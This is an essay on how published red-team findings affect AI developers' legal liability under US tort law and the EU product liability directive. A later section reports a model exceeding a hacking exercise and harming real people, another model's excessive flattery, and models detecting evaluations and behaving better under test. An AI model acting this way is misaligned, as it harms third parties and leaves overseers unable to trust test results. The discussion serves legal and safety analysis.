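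The objection is much less persuasive when the output has no value to anyone, as when a chatbot encourages a man with epilepsy to give up his pills. Ramakrishnan accepts this and proposes a special rule within negligence for clear malfunctions, such as encouraging suicide or endorsing a psychotic user's delusions. The malfunction itself would be enough evidence of carelessness for the case to reach a jury, and a judge might also require the developer to prove that it had been careful. Under this rule, the man's lawyers could rely on the transcript and would need the lab's paper only to rebut the developer's evidence of care.

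The disagreement is therefore mostly about harm from useful answers, such as a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. Someone who thinks the injured patient should not have to go without compensation so that everyone else can have free medical advice will probably prefer strict liability. Ramakrishnan thinks it can be right to leave some injured people uncompensated so that others keep a valuable service.

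### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a bill for state legislatures to adopt. The bill would make advanced general-purpose models products and their developers manufacturers, which would end the argument over whether a chatbot is a service, at least for those models. Developers would be responsible for harmful outputs "without regard to whether the specific output was foreseen by any person", and could not argue in their defense that the model had behaved unexpectedly.

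The bill is less strict than that language suggests, because a plaintiff must still prove a defect. Whether a model is defective "shall be determined under the existing doctrines" of the state's own product liability law. The court must also consider several factors, including whether the model gave people "a genuine capacity [...] to understand, direct, and countermand its operations" in a way that could have prevented the harm. Other factors include safeguards against misuse, monitoring after release and the quality of testing before it.

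Knowledge matters to many of these factors. Under the bill, safety measures should match "foreseeable risks", and red teams should have enough independence, time and access to find foreseeable failures. A failure-to-warn claim requires that the company "knew or should have known" of the risk. Courts must consider the state of the art at the time, although a developer that followed it could still lose. In the epilepsy case, the lab's paper would help show that the developer monitored poorly and should have warned users. The man could also bring a design-defect claim without proving that anyone had foreseen the chatbot's exact words.

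For at least six years, developers would have to keep their test results, incident reports and records of any decisions to release a model despite known risks. If a developer could not produce these records, the court could assume the records would have hurt the developer's case. This works better for missing records than for tests that were never run, but the court could also count inadequate testing as evidence of a defect.

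*We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a Rhode Island bill, S0358, that would make even a careful developer liable when its AI injured someone in a way that would count as negligent or intentional if a person had done it. The bill would also presume that the AI had whatever state of mind the claim required. A published finding would matter very little under such a rule. But the bill covered only people who were not using the AI, so the man with epilepsy could not have relied on it. The article argues that relying heavily on liability is premature while safety practices are still changing and judges lack technical expertise.

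### The European Union's directive

Europe has had a form of strict product liability since 1985. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) updates it for software and applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs products released earlier. Since developers often change the model behind a chatbot without changing its name, courts may have to decide which versions count as new products.

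Software counts as a product whether a company sells it or gives it away in the course of business. DataGuidance (2024) notes that the directive's preamble describes developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the developer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue its importer or authorised representative in Europe. Compensation covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so a plaintiff with a diagnosed psychiatric injury would not face the doubts in American law about purely emotional harm. No contract term can exclude this liability.

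A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its "reasonably foreseeable use", among other things, so they look at how people will probably use the product. Asking a general-purpose chatbot about medication is surely such a use. A product can be defective even if its developer did not foresee the fault. In a case under the 1985 rules, about a strap on a baby's sleeping bag that had injured a child's eye, an English appeal judge said it was irrelevant whether the producer had known or should have known of the hazard before the accident.

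The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other, but the directive makes this easier. Courts in most EU countries give plaintiffs much less access to a company's documents than American discovery does. Under the directive, a plaintiff who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets. For the man with epilepsy, the lab's paper and his own transcript should make the claim plausible enough to obtain the developer's tests and logs.

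The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose evidence it has to disclose;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable or ordinary use.

Once the plaintiff has established a defect, the court also presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect. A seizure is typical damage when a chatbot encourages people with epilepsy to stop their medication. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that the man had already decided to stop, but it would have to produce the evidence.

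A further presumption covers technically complex cases. If the plaintiff still faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or causation after disclosure, the plaintiff need only show that the element in question is likely. Published research could be especially useful, because an outside lab's measurements may show that a fault is likely even when nobody can explain how the model produced it.

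The European Union also makes developers responsible for products they still control, and being able to supply updates counts as control. Normally a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. That defence is not available if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as these are within the manufacturer's control. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers therefore cannot avoid liability by showing that the original version was safe. The position is less clear for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can publish a safer version but cannot make people install it.

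### The development-risk defence

The directive keeps one important defence based on knowledge, which lawyers call the development-risk defence. A company avoids liability if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

The leading case on what counts as knowledge is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (C-300/95, 1997). Britain's version of the 1985 directive referred to what "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to have discovered. The European Commission argued that this turned strict liability into negligence, because a company could avoid liability by showing that its industry had taken the usual precautions.

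The court dismissed the Commission's case, mainly because no British court had yet interpreted the words that way, but it defined the defence narrowly. The defence depends on the most advanced knowledge anywhere in science and technology, regardless of what the industry normally does or what the company knew. The law presumes that the company had that knowledge. But the knowledge must have been "accessible" when the company released the product, and the court left the details of that condition to later cases.

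Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, who advised the court, had explained accessibility by comparing an American university researcher who publishes in an international English-language journal with an academic in Manchuria who publishes similar work in a local Chinese-language journal that never leaves the region. He thought it unreasonable to hold a European manufacturer liable because of the Manchurian paper. In his view, courts should consider whether the information had a realistic chance of circulating, given factors such as its place of origin, its language and the journal's reach. Tesauro also thought that one isolated opinion that a product might be dangerous was enough to defeat the defence, even if other scientists disagreed.

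By these standards, a public red-team finding will usually defeat the defence if the researchers published it in time. A paper that anyone can read online in English is about as accessible as research can be. Even publication in an obscure journal, as in Tesauro's example, is a weaker excuse now that researchers can post their work online and software can translate it within seconds. A developer could object that only one lab had found the problem and nobody had replicated the result. That objection might help in an American negligence case, but not much under Tesauro's approach.

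A private finding is harder to classify. In *A & Others v National Blood Authority & Others* (2001), a High Court case in London, Mr Justice Burton suggested that the modern equivalent of the Manchurian paper was unpublished research kept in a company's own laboratory. That makes sense for a rival's secret tests, but it would be strange if a developer could hide its own red-team results and then claim that nobody could have discovered the defect. The developer's own discovery probably proves that the defect was discoverable, though Burton did not have to decide the point.

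His case also bears on a problem that chatbot developers are likely to raise, which is that they may know a small share of conversations will go wrong but be unable to tell which. The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors had known of the danger since the 1970s, and between 1% and 3% of British donated blood carried the virus, but no test could identify the infected bags until 1989. The blood authority argued that the defence should protect it because it could not have found the defect in any particular bag. Mondaq's *Hepatitis C Judgment* (2001) explains that Burton rejected this and held that a producer that knew or should have known of the risk supplied the product at its own risk. The developer in the epilepsy case is in a similar position, since the lab had shown that some conversations would go wrong, and under Burton's reasoning it would not matter that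 the developer could not predict which ones.

Other European courts have disagreed about this. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the defence in 1995 after a mineral water bottle exploded because of a crack the factory's inspections had missed. In 1999 an Amsterdam court accepted it in a case about HIV-infected blood, because no available test could have found the virus in that donation. Burton's judgment does not bind courts in the EU, and they may prefer the Dutch approach. Even that approach would not clearly protect the epilepsy developer, which could have found and reduced this kind of failure by running the lab's scripts.

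The development risks defence may fail even without a published finding, because the company must prove that the defect was undiscoverable, which is harder than proving that nobody had discovered it. In *Abouzaid v Mothercare* (2000), a case about a child's sleeping bag, the company argued that there had been no earlier reports of such an accident. The English Court of Appeal rejected the defence because a simple practical test would have revealed the danger. If a red team finds a fault using ordinary prompts, that likewise shows that the developer could have found it. A paper published after the injury could still be good evidence of this if its methods were available beforehand. The defence seems most likely to succeed when researchers needed a new technique to find the fault.

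The new directive also changes the date at which courts assess knowledge. Under the 1985 law, they looked at what science could reveal when the company put the product into circulation. The new text adds the period when the product was within the manufacturer's control. Suppose the developer first released the epilepsy chatbot in January, when nobody could have found the fault. Under the old rule, it might have had a defence, because the lab did not publish until March. Under the new rule, the paper should count against it, since the developer still controlled the chatbot in November. The text joins the two periods with "or", so a developer might argue that the release date is enough. Courts will probably reject that reading because it would leave the added words with little purpose.

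A developer that loses the defence could still win the case, because the man would need to prove a defect and a court might decide that people cannot expect a chatbot to be right about everything. In the blood case, Burton thought it irrelevant whether the authority could have avoided the risk. Later English judgments, including *Wilkes v DePuy International* (2016), have allowed courts to consider avoidability when deciding how much safety people are entitled to expect. If EU courts do the same, the developer could argue that no chatbot is perfect, and the lab's paper could then help show how far this one fell short.

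### What remains for national law

EU directives take effect through national legislation, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass it. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but an injured person generally cannot sue a private company under the directive itself. The law may therefore differ in practice between countries for some time.

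Countries may also exclude the development-risk defence. Finland and Luxembourg did so under the 1985 law, and the new directive lets states keep such rules if they notify the Commission by the same deadline. A state can also remove the defence for specific categories of products if the public interest justifies it and the measure is proportionate. A country that did this for chatbots could hold developers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered.

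The EU had also planned a law for claims based on fault. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped plaintiffs obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, would have presumed that a developer's fault had caused the harmful output. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". People whose losses fall outside the product directive, such as a job applicant rejected because an AI system discriminated against them, must rely mainly on national law. If that law requires proof of fault, they may again have to show what the developer knew or should have known.

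## Which findings count as the developer's knowledge

A plaintiff who has to prove fault can rely on what the developer knew or should have known. American courts expect manufacturers to know a great deal. The classic statement of this expectation is in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), in which the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied Texas law to makers of asbestos insulation.

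Clarence Borel installed insulation from 1936 until asbestosis, a lung disease, disabled him in 1969. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed it dissolved in the lungs. He sued the insulation's manufacturers but died before the trial, and his widow continued the case. The manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger until about 1968.

Borel's side answered with published research. A doctor in England had described asbestosis in a textile worker in 1924, and American researchers had reported cases among insulation workers by 1934. One expert witness testified that "dozens and dozens" of articles had appeared before 1935. The makers' expert conceded that the danger was common knowledge in the 1930s. The court upheld a verdict of about $79,000.

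The court held manufacturers to "the knowledge and skill of an expert". A manufacturer must at least keep up with research on its product, and the law presumes that it knows what the research has shown. It must also test the product, and test it more where the danger is greater. None of the asbestos makers had tested how their insulation affected the people who installed it. The court added that a manufacturer may not "rely unquestioningly on others to sound the hue and cry".

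Under this standard, the epilepsy chatbot's developer could not defend itself by proving that nobody on its staff had read the lab's paper. Because it also had a duty to test, it might even have difficulty defending against a claim over an injury in February, before the paper came out.

The expert standard has limits. Ten years before *Borel*, in *Lartigue v. R J Reynolds Tobacco Company*, the same court upheld a verdict for two cigarette makers. The trial judge had told jurors that a maker is not liable for harmful effects that no developed human skill or foresight could have revealed. *Borel* also does not bind California's courts, so the California Supreme Court's decision in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991) is more relevant to the families suing OpenAI. *Anderson* requires actual or constructive knowledge of the risk even in a strict liability claim for failure to warn,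 and measures constructive knowledge by the generally recognised and prevailing best science of the time. A developer could argue that one lab's result was not yet generally recognised.

*Borel* can be reconciled with Choi's view that a reasonable developer need not build in cutting-edge research, because learning about a danger is different from adopting a new technique to prevent it. The epilepsy developer might have been entitled to ignore an experimental training method that the lab recommended, but it would have a much weaker excuse for not rerunning the 200 scripts.

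### Proving knowledge in court

Evidence of actual knowledge usually comes from a company's own files, such as an email with the paper attached, a ticket in the bug tracker, or the minutes of a safety meeting. The law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn in the course of their jobs, so a safety researcher's reading of the paper would count for more than a salesperson's. Circumstantial evidence can also be enough, as it was for the allegations about Google in *Garcia*.

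A plaintiff can prove constructive knowledge without showing that anyone at the developer read the finding. An expert witness can testify about how widely the finding had circulated, what other developers were doing about it, and what an ordinary test would have revealed.

The developer may object that the paper is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. Courts are wary of hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine the author. But the rule against hearsay does not apply when the plaintiff offers the paper only to show that the developer had been warned. Suppose a customer tells a shop manager that there is oil on the floor, and somebody later slips. A witness who overheard the customer can repeat the remark to show that the manager had a reason to look, but the plaintiff needs other evidence to prove that there was oil.

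So the man with epilepsy could use the paper to show that the developer had a reason to check its chatbot in March. That use would not let him prove that the chatbot had failed in 14 of 200 conversations. The judge can instruct jurors to keep the two uses apart, though they probably don't always manage to.

To prove the failures themselves, the plaintiff could call one of the researchers to testify, or hire an expert to rerun the scripts if the old version of the model is still available. Under the federal rules, an expert witness can also read a publication to the jury if someone has established it as a reliable authority. This helps with respected journal articles but probably not with most preprints.

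### The same finding in six forms

Suppose the epilepsy result had reached the world by some other route than the lab's paper.

The man's case would be easiest if the developer had reported the 14 failures in its own system card, because the card would prove actual knowledge. He could also use the card as evidence of the failure rate, since a company's own statements can be used against it as evidence of the facts they state. The developer could still argue that it had fixed the problem before November.

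A government institute's report is nearly as good evidence of the developer's knowledge if the institute dealt directly with the developer. In July 2026, during a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI published its account on 4 August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) repeats the figures. After that, Anthropic could hardly deny knowing about the behaviour. It could point out, though, that the test was unlike ordinary use, because the model had internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general release models.

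American courts can admit the findings of an authorised official investigation as evidence that they are true, unless the findings seem untrustworthy. A judge would have to decide whether tests by a British institute qualify. Some official findings are too general to prove much. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that testers could get around the safeguards of every system they tried. Although this puts every developer on notice, it doesn't identify which safeguards any of them should repair. A developer could even cite the announcement in its defence, because the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way past a model's rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

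If the lab had sent its transcripts to the developer's address for reporting flaws, the developer would have had notice from about the day they arrived, whether or not the lab ever published. The developer might answer that it receives thousands of reports and that this one was vague. To be convincing, it would need records, such as a log showing that staff ranked reports by severity and reached this one within a reasonable time, because a jury will have little sympathy for a company that invites reports and then leaves them unread.

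A peer-reviewed paper fits *Borel* best because independent experts have checked the method and the court presumed that manufacturers know the research on their products. The developer's best answer is often that review can take many months, and the company may have replaced the tested model by the time the article appears.

Preprints appear sooner, but nobody has reviewed them, and there are far more of them than any safety team can read. Developers' own researchers routinely publish this way, however, so a company can hardly claim it had no reason to pay attention to preprints. The plaintiff's case is stronger if other researchers replicated or cited the result, or if journalists covered it. A preprint that names the product in its title also helps the plaintiff a great deal, because any company can search for its own product's name.

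A screenshot on social media is the weakest of the six. The user may have faked it, or cut off an earlier message asking the chatbot to play a villain. One such post probably doesn't oblige a developer to act, but hundreds of similar ones may oblige it to investigate. In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days after users posted examples of its excessive flattery, and Sam Altman publicly acknowledged the problem. Those posts are good evidence of what OpenAI knew from then on, but no evidence of what it knew when Adam Raine died, two weeks before the update.

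This order is only a rough guide, because a post that an employee replied to is better evidence of actual knowledge than a journal article that nobody at the company opened.

### Earlier versions and rival models

Many findings will concern a version the injured person never used. Suppose the lab had tested the chatbot's January version and the man had used one from October. The paper would still have given the developer a reason to rerun the scripts on the new version, especially if it was built from the old one. Only the developer knows exactly what it changed, so it seems fair to expect it to explain why the old result no longer applied. A good explanation would need more than a new version number, such as a retest with no failures.

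A finding about a rival's model can also put a developer on notice. Much of the early asbestos research concerned textile factories, yet the *Borel* court counted it when deciding whether insulation makers could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers. A chatbot developer that read about the epilepsy failure in a competitor's product would have had a reason to try the scripts on its own chatbot.

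That reason is stronger the more alike the products are. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran AISI's hacking exercise in simulation. They found the most pronounced problems in Mythos 5 but similar results in other companies' models. Those companies would now have trouble dismissing the incident as a peculiarity of Anthropic's training. But a failure that every developer shares can also help the defence, because the plaintiff cannot point to a competitor that had already solved it.

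### Findings that the developer could not reproduce

A developer may say that it tried the lab's scripts and nothing went wrong. This is a good answer only if it tried them enough times, because a chatbot can respond differently each time. If the chatbot fails in 7% of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures is about 23% in 20 independent attempts (0.93^20) and less than one in a million in 200. A developer that saw no failures in 200 attempts would have a strong reason to think that the lab had made a mistake or that an update had removed the problem.

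The lab may also have left out important details, such as the system's settings or the earlier part of each conversation. A reasonable developer would probably ask for them before closing the matter, since sending an email takes little effort.

Whether a developer can rely on its own contrary test results depends on the type of claim. The California Supreme Court said in *Anderson* that a manufacturer whose own tests contradicted those of other scientists might reasonably decide not to warn anyone, and so might escape liability for negligence. Under strict liability, it would still be liable for failing to warn of a danger known to the scientific community. One disputed preprint would probably not establish that knowledge, but several independent replications could, even if the developer sincerely trusted its own result.

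### The comparison with software security

Courts and regulators have more experience with published security vulnerabilities than with published red-team findings. Security researchers list these vulnerabilities in public databases, usually with the affected versions and often with a fix. Fathom, an AI governance group, notes that negligence claims over data breaches often accuse a company of ignoring known vulnerabilities.

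Equifax, an American credit reporting company, is the best-known example. In early March 2017, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Apache Struts, free software that Equifax used on a website where consumers disputed errors in their credit files. The software's maintainers released a fix the next day. Equifax received a government alert on 9 March and sent it to more than 400 employees, telling them to install the fix within 48 hours. The complaint described by the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleges that the person responsible for the vulnerable system did not receive the alert.

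Within a week, Equifax scanned its network for the flaw but missed it because it had set up the scanner badly. Hackers got in on 13 May and stayed until the end of July. They stole the names and dates of birth of about 147 million people, and nearly as many Social Security numbers.

On 22 July 2019, the FTC (2019) announced a settlement of at least $575 million with Equifax. Equifax agreed to pay $300 million into a consumer fund, $175 million to states and territories, and a $100 million penalty to the federal consumer finance regulator, plus up to $125 million more if the fund ran out. The FTC had relied on laws against unfair business practices and on data security rules for financial companies, not on negligence.

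Consumers sued Equifax for negligence over its data breach. In January 2019, a federal judge in Atlanta let their main claim proceed, finding that Equifax owed a duty of care because it had allegedly known of a foreseeable risk and failed to take reasonable precautions. He noted that Equifax had seen breaches at other companies, including its rival Experian. This supports treating a competitor's failure as notice. He also worried that finding no duty would encourage companies to ignore known risks.

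A few months later, Georgia's supreme court weakened that ruling in *Department of Labor v. McConnell* by rejecting a general duty not to expose "all the world" to unreasonable risks, on which the judge had partly relied. In *Ramirez v. Paradies Shops* (2023), a federal appeals court still allowed a worker to sue an employer under Georgia law over a foreseeable data breach.

The comparison with AI mainly helps show what a company should do after it receives a warning. Equifax had actual knowledge of the flaw and reacted within hours. Regulators complained that nobody checked whether the instructions had worked. A developer that forwards the epilepsy paper to its safety team and hears nothing more is in much the same position.

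The Equifax case is less useful for deciding what counts as a warning. Equifax received an official alert about a specific program, and a free fix was available. No public list of chatbot failures has comparable standing, and the lab could not have told the developer which file to replace.

### When the developer and deployer know different things

Equifax was using Struts, which others maintained, so its position was closer to an AI deployer's than a developer's. The maintainers had found the problem and published a fix. In other breaches, both the developer and the organisations using the software may be at fault. MOVEit, a file-transfer program, was attacked in 2023. A federal judge allowed negligence claims over the attack to proceed against its developer, Progress Software, according to MLex's *Progress, users beat some US claims in MOVEit case*. Hagens Berman (2025), a law firm representing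 plaintiffs, quotes the court as also finding it "plausible" that organisations using the program directly had breached their own duty to protect people's data.

The MOVEit attackers used a flaw that nobody had publicly listed, so the plaintiffs cannot say that Progress ignored a warning about it. They need to argue constructive knowledge by showing that reasonable care would have found or contained the flaw.

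Suppose a pharmacy chain builds a medication reminder on the epilepsy developer's model. A court applying *Borel*'s approach to each company would expect the developer to know the research on its model, and the chain to know that many of its customers take drugs they cannot safely stop. If customers complain to the chain about bad advice, the chain has actual knowledge. The developer may have none until someone passes the complaints on, unless it can read the conversations itself or its contract requires the chain to report problems. The chain would not ordinarily be responsible for knowing the results of tests that the developer had kept private.

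A developer cannot avoid responsibility for warning users just by selling through someone else. The asbestos makers argued that insulation contractors, not manufacturers, should have warned the workers. The court rejected this argument but recognised that the outcome might differ if a contractor had known of the danger and deliberately passed the product on without a warning.

### How much a clean test proves

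Test results can also help the developer. OpenAI's defence in *Raine* relies partly on GPT-4o having passed its safety tests before release. But a clean result is weak evidence if the test could not have found the fault. Equifax's scanner, for example, missed the vulnerability that attackers exploited in its 2017 breach.

The asbestos makers had made a similar mistake when they relied on a 1945 survey of insulation workers in Navy shipyards. The researchers had found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of the workers they examined had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear. The researchers themselves had cautioned that the survey did not show the long-term effect of breathing dust.

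A newer problem in AI testing is that a model may detect a test and behave better during it, much as drivers slow down when they see a police car. Its clean record would then overstate how safely it behaves with real users.

The evidence for this has grown. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports weakening in several of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the researchers had expected. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

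Anthropic has examined the model's internal workings to try to measure whether it acts on the possibility that it is being tested, beyond merely considering it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that the company's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that awareness of being in a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, so readers cannot tell whether the clean results are slightly flattering or badly misleading.

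The effect could be large. Suppose the epilepsy chatbot fails in 7% of real conversations where the user raises the subject, but detects nine tests out of ten and never fails the ones it detects. A run of 200 test conversations would then produce 1.4 failures on average instead of 14. About a quarter of such runs would produce none, in which case the developer could honestly report that it had found no failures.

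Nobody knows how close any chatbot comes to this, and even specialists with good access can disagree about a particular model. After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because their training had improved or because they knew they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

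Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat a model's attacks on people in tests as important evidence, even if the model suspected a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but the researchers found its justifications invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. A developer that dismisses a damaging test result because the model thought the situation was simulated should therefore expect scepticism.

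A clean test result can still help to defeat a negligence claim, because a jury may well decide that a developer did enough if it used the best tests available and they revealed nothing. But the developers of the most advanced models have now read evidence that models recognise tests, and Anthropic has published such evidence itself, so they are on notice that a clean result may mislead them. A careful developer would check the result against real conversations, or build tests from real conversations so that the model is less likely to recognise them as tests.

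The plaintiff can also demand the transcripts of the clean tests in discovery, including any reasoning the model wrote down. If the chatbot wrote in most of them that the patient was probably an evaluator, the developer would have to explain why it trusted the score.

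## How closely a finding must match the harm

The lab in the epilepsy case showed that the chatbot sometimes encouraged people to stop taking their pills, but not that a man would have a seizure on the stairs and break his back. Whether the paper made his injury foreseeable depends partly on how specifically the injury is described. Abungu expects plaintiffs to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to focus on the particular chain of events. According to the law review article *Foreseeability Conventions*, critics have complained for more than a century that a court can call almost any consequence foreseeable or unforeseeable.

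The man's claim comes out differently at three levels of detail:

| Description of the injury | Duty | Breach | Proximate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot harmed someone | Clearly foreseeable, which favours a duty | Little help to the man, since any chatbot might harm someone | Too broad to exclude anything, so a court would want more detail |
| The chatbot encouraged someone to stop necessary medication, and he was hurt | Foreseeable in most states, especially after the lab's paper | Strong evidence, because the developer could have rerun the scripts and looked for a fix | Foreseeable, because seizures and falls are typical results |
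| The chatbot told this man that giving up his pills was self-respect, and he broke his back on the stairs | Possibly unforeseeable in a state that looks for specific facts | Mostly irrelevant, because jurors consider the danger beforehand | Unforeseeable only if the court insists on the exact sequence |

The lab's paper helps the man most at the middle level of detail, because he hardly needs it to show that chatbots can do harm, and no paper could have predicted the staircase.

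Courts usually use something like the middle level for breach and proximate cause. For breach, most states do not require the exact injury to have been foreseeable. For proximate cause, a Connecticut court asked whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". Abungu cites an old railway case in which a collision sent a locomotive around a circular track until it hit the same passenger's train again, and the court still held the injury foreseeable. But jurors do consider the specific injury to the specific plaintiff for proximate cause, and a sufficiently strange chain of events can defeat a claim, though a fall during a seizure is not strange.

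### Disagreement between states over duty

States differ much more about duty. The disagreement goes back at least to *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). In Owen's (2009) account, someone clumsily helped a man onto a moving train and dislodged his package, which contained fireworks. The fireworks exploded and knocked over scales, which hit a passenger at the other end of the platform. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have predicted harm to her. Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a general duty of care and that foreseeability belongs under proximate cause, where a jury can consider it.

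*The Hidden Legacy of Palsgraf* (Cardi, 2011) surveyed the case law of every American jurisdiction. Abungu reports that Cardi found foreseeability "nearly ubiquitous" in decisions about duty, and that courts often called it the most important factor. But they disagreed about what had to be foreseeable. Roughly equal numbers referred to the harm, harm to the particular plaintiff, the risk, or just foreseeability, without saying of what.

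The courts also assessed foreseeability at different levels of detail. Most examined the particular plaintiff's injury or risk. Others asked whether the defendant's conduct had created a class of risk that included the injury, though this often led them back to the particular facts. Only a few consistently asked whether the conduct had created a general kind of risk and left the specific injury to the proximate cause analysis.

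A few states have removed foreseeability from the duty analysis. Arizona and Wisconsin had done so by the time of the survey, and Kentucky and New Mexico followed in 2013 and 2014. They reason that judges often misuse foreseeability when deciding duty, and that it depends so heavily on facts that juries should decide it. *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* (Steenson, 2023) describes two other approaches. Oregon leaves foreseeability to juries except in the most extreme cases, while Minnesota requires foreseeability of the specific facts but sends close cases to a jury.

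The same paper could therefore matter at different stages of a case in different states. In Arizona, the epilepsy developer could not end the case early by arguing that the paper failed to predict the injury, but it could make that argument to the jury. In Minnesota, it could make the argument to the judge first, and the man would benefit from showing how closely the lab's scripts resembled his own conversation. Abungu's proposed duty rule would remove most of this variation for autonomous agents.

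### California's general categories

California courts still consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, but they apply it broadly. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a supermarket's truck driver had stopped to eat beside a freeway, in an area marked for emergency parking only. Adelelmo Cabral's pickup left the road at high speed and hit the back of the truck's trailer, killing him. The jury put 90% of the fault on Cabral and 10% on the truck driver. An appeals court then threw out the verdict, partly because it thought such a crash was too remote to be foreseeable.

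The Supreme Court of California reversed that decision. The supermarket argued that it owed a duty only if something made an accident likely at that particular place. The court replied that, for duty, it was enough that a vehicle parked by a freeway might generally be hit by one that was out of control. It did not matter to that question whether the truck was 16 feet from the traffic or 6 or 26, or why Cabral had left the road. Those details were for the jury to weigh, and they probably helped the supermarket, since the jury assigned it such a small share of the fault.

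The court also used the state's traffic manual, which recommended keeping at least 30 feet beside a freeway clear of obstacles because studies had found that this allowed about 80% of out-of-control vehicles to recover. Nobody had introduced the manual at trial, but the court explained that judges may consult publications when deciding what the law is. A California judge deciding whether the epilepsy developer owed a duty could likewise read the lab's paper without first resolving whether a jury could treat its results as true. Because the manual covered freeways in general, research on chatbots in general could serve the same purpose.

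*Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016) is the asbestos decision that the judges in *Modisette* distinguished from Apple's case. Johnny Kesner often stayed with his uncle, who came home from a brake factory with asbestos dust on his clothes. Kesner later developed mesothelioma, a cancer closely associated with asbestos, and died. The court considered his case together with that of Lynne Haver, whose former husband had worked for a railway.

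The court held that household exposure was not "categorically unforeseeable." Only the general character of the harm had to be foreseeable, so the employers did not have to foresee that Kesner would roughhouse with his uncle or that Haver would wash her husband's clothes. Safety standards had recommended separating work clothes from street clothes since at least 1952. In 1965, a British journal reported fatal cases among people whose only exposure was living with an asbestos worker. In 1972, federal rules required changing rooms and separate lockers.

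The employers objected that scientists had not agreed about the danger of asbestos that workers carried home. The court found no authority requiring a consensus before a harm could be foreseeable for purposes of duty. This helps plaintiffs who rely on a new and disputed result, though *Anderson* requires generally recognised science for a strict failure-to-warn claim.

Washington Legal Foundation's *California's Latest Litigation Invitation* (2017) criticises the court for asking whether exposure was foreseeable while avoiding the question of whether anyone knew that sporadic exposure did harm. The criticism is only partly fair, because the court did cite evidence of fatal household cases. Still, much of its discussion was about how dust travels, which nobody could seriously dispute. A plaintiff suing over a chatbot could likewise argue only that people will obviously ask about their medication,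 but the developer needs to foresee that the answers may hurt them.

*Kesner* also limits who can sue. The employers' duty covers people who live with an asbestos worker but not someone who regularly shares a car with one, even if that person's exposure was foreseeable. The court wanted an identifiable category of plaintiffs who were likely to have been harmed. Suppose the man with epilepsy had been driving during his seizure and hit a pedestrian. The accident would be easy to foresee, but a judge might still worry about how many strangers could sue a developer over what its users do.

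### The risk that made the conduct careless

A plaintiff who establishes a duty must still connect the injury to the defendant's carelessness. The Third Restatement of Torts limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct negligent. Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause* gives the example of a driver who is speeding when a boulder falls on the car and injures a passenger. If the driver had been going slower, the boulder would have missed the car. But the driver is usually not liable, because speeding is careless due to the risk of a crash and doesn't make a falling boulder any more likely.

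In the epilepsy case, ignoring the fault was careless because people who stop their medication may have seizures. The man's fall resulted from that risk. Suppose instead that he became so absorbed in the conversation that he forgot a pan on the stove and burned his hand. If the chatbot had simply told him to keep taking his pills, he might have returned to the kitchen in time. The fault would be a factual cause of the burn, but the burn would be unrelated to the danger the lab reported.

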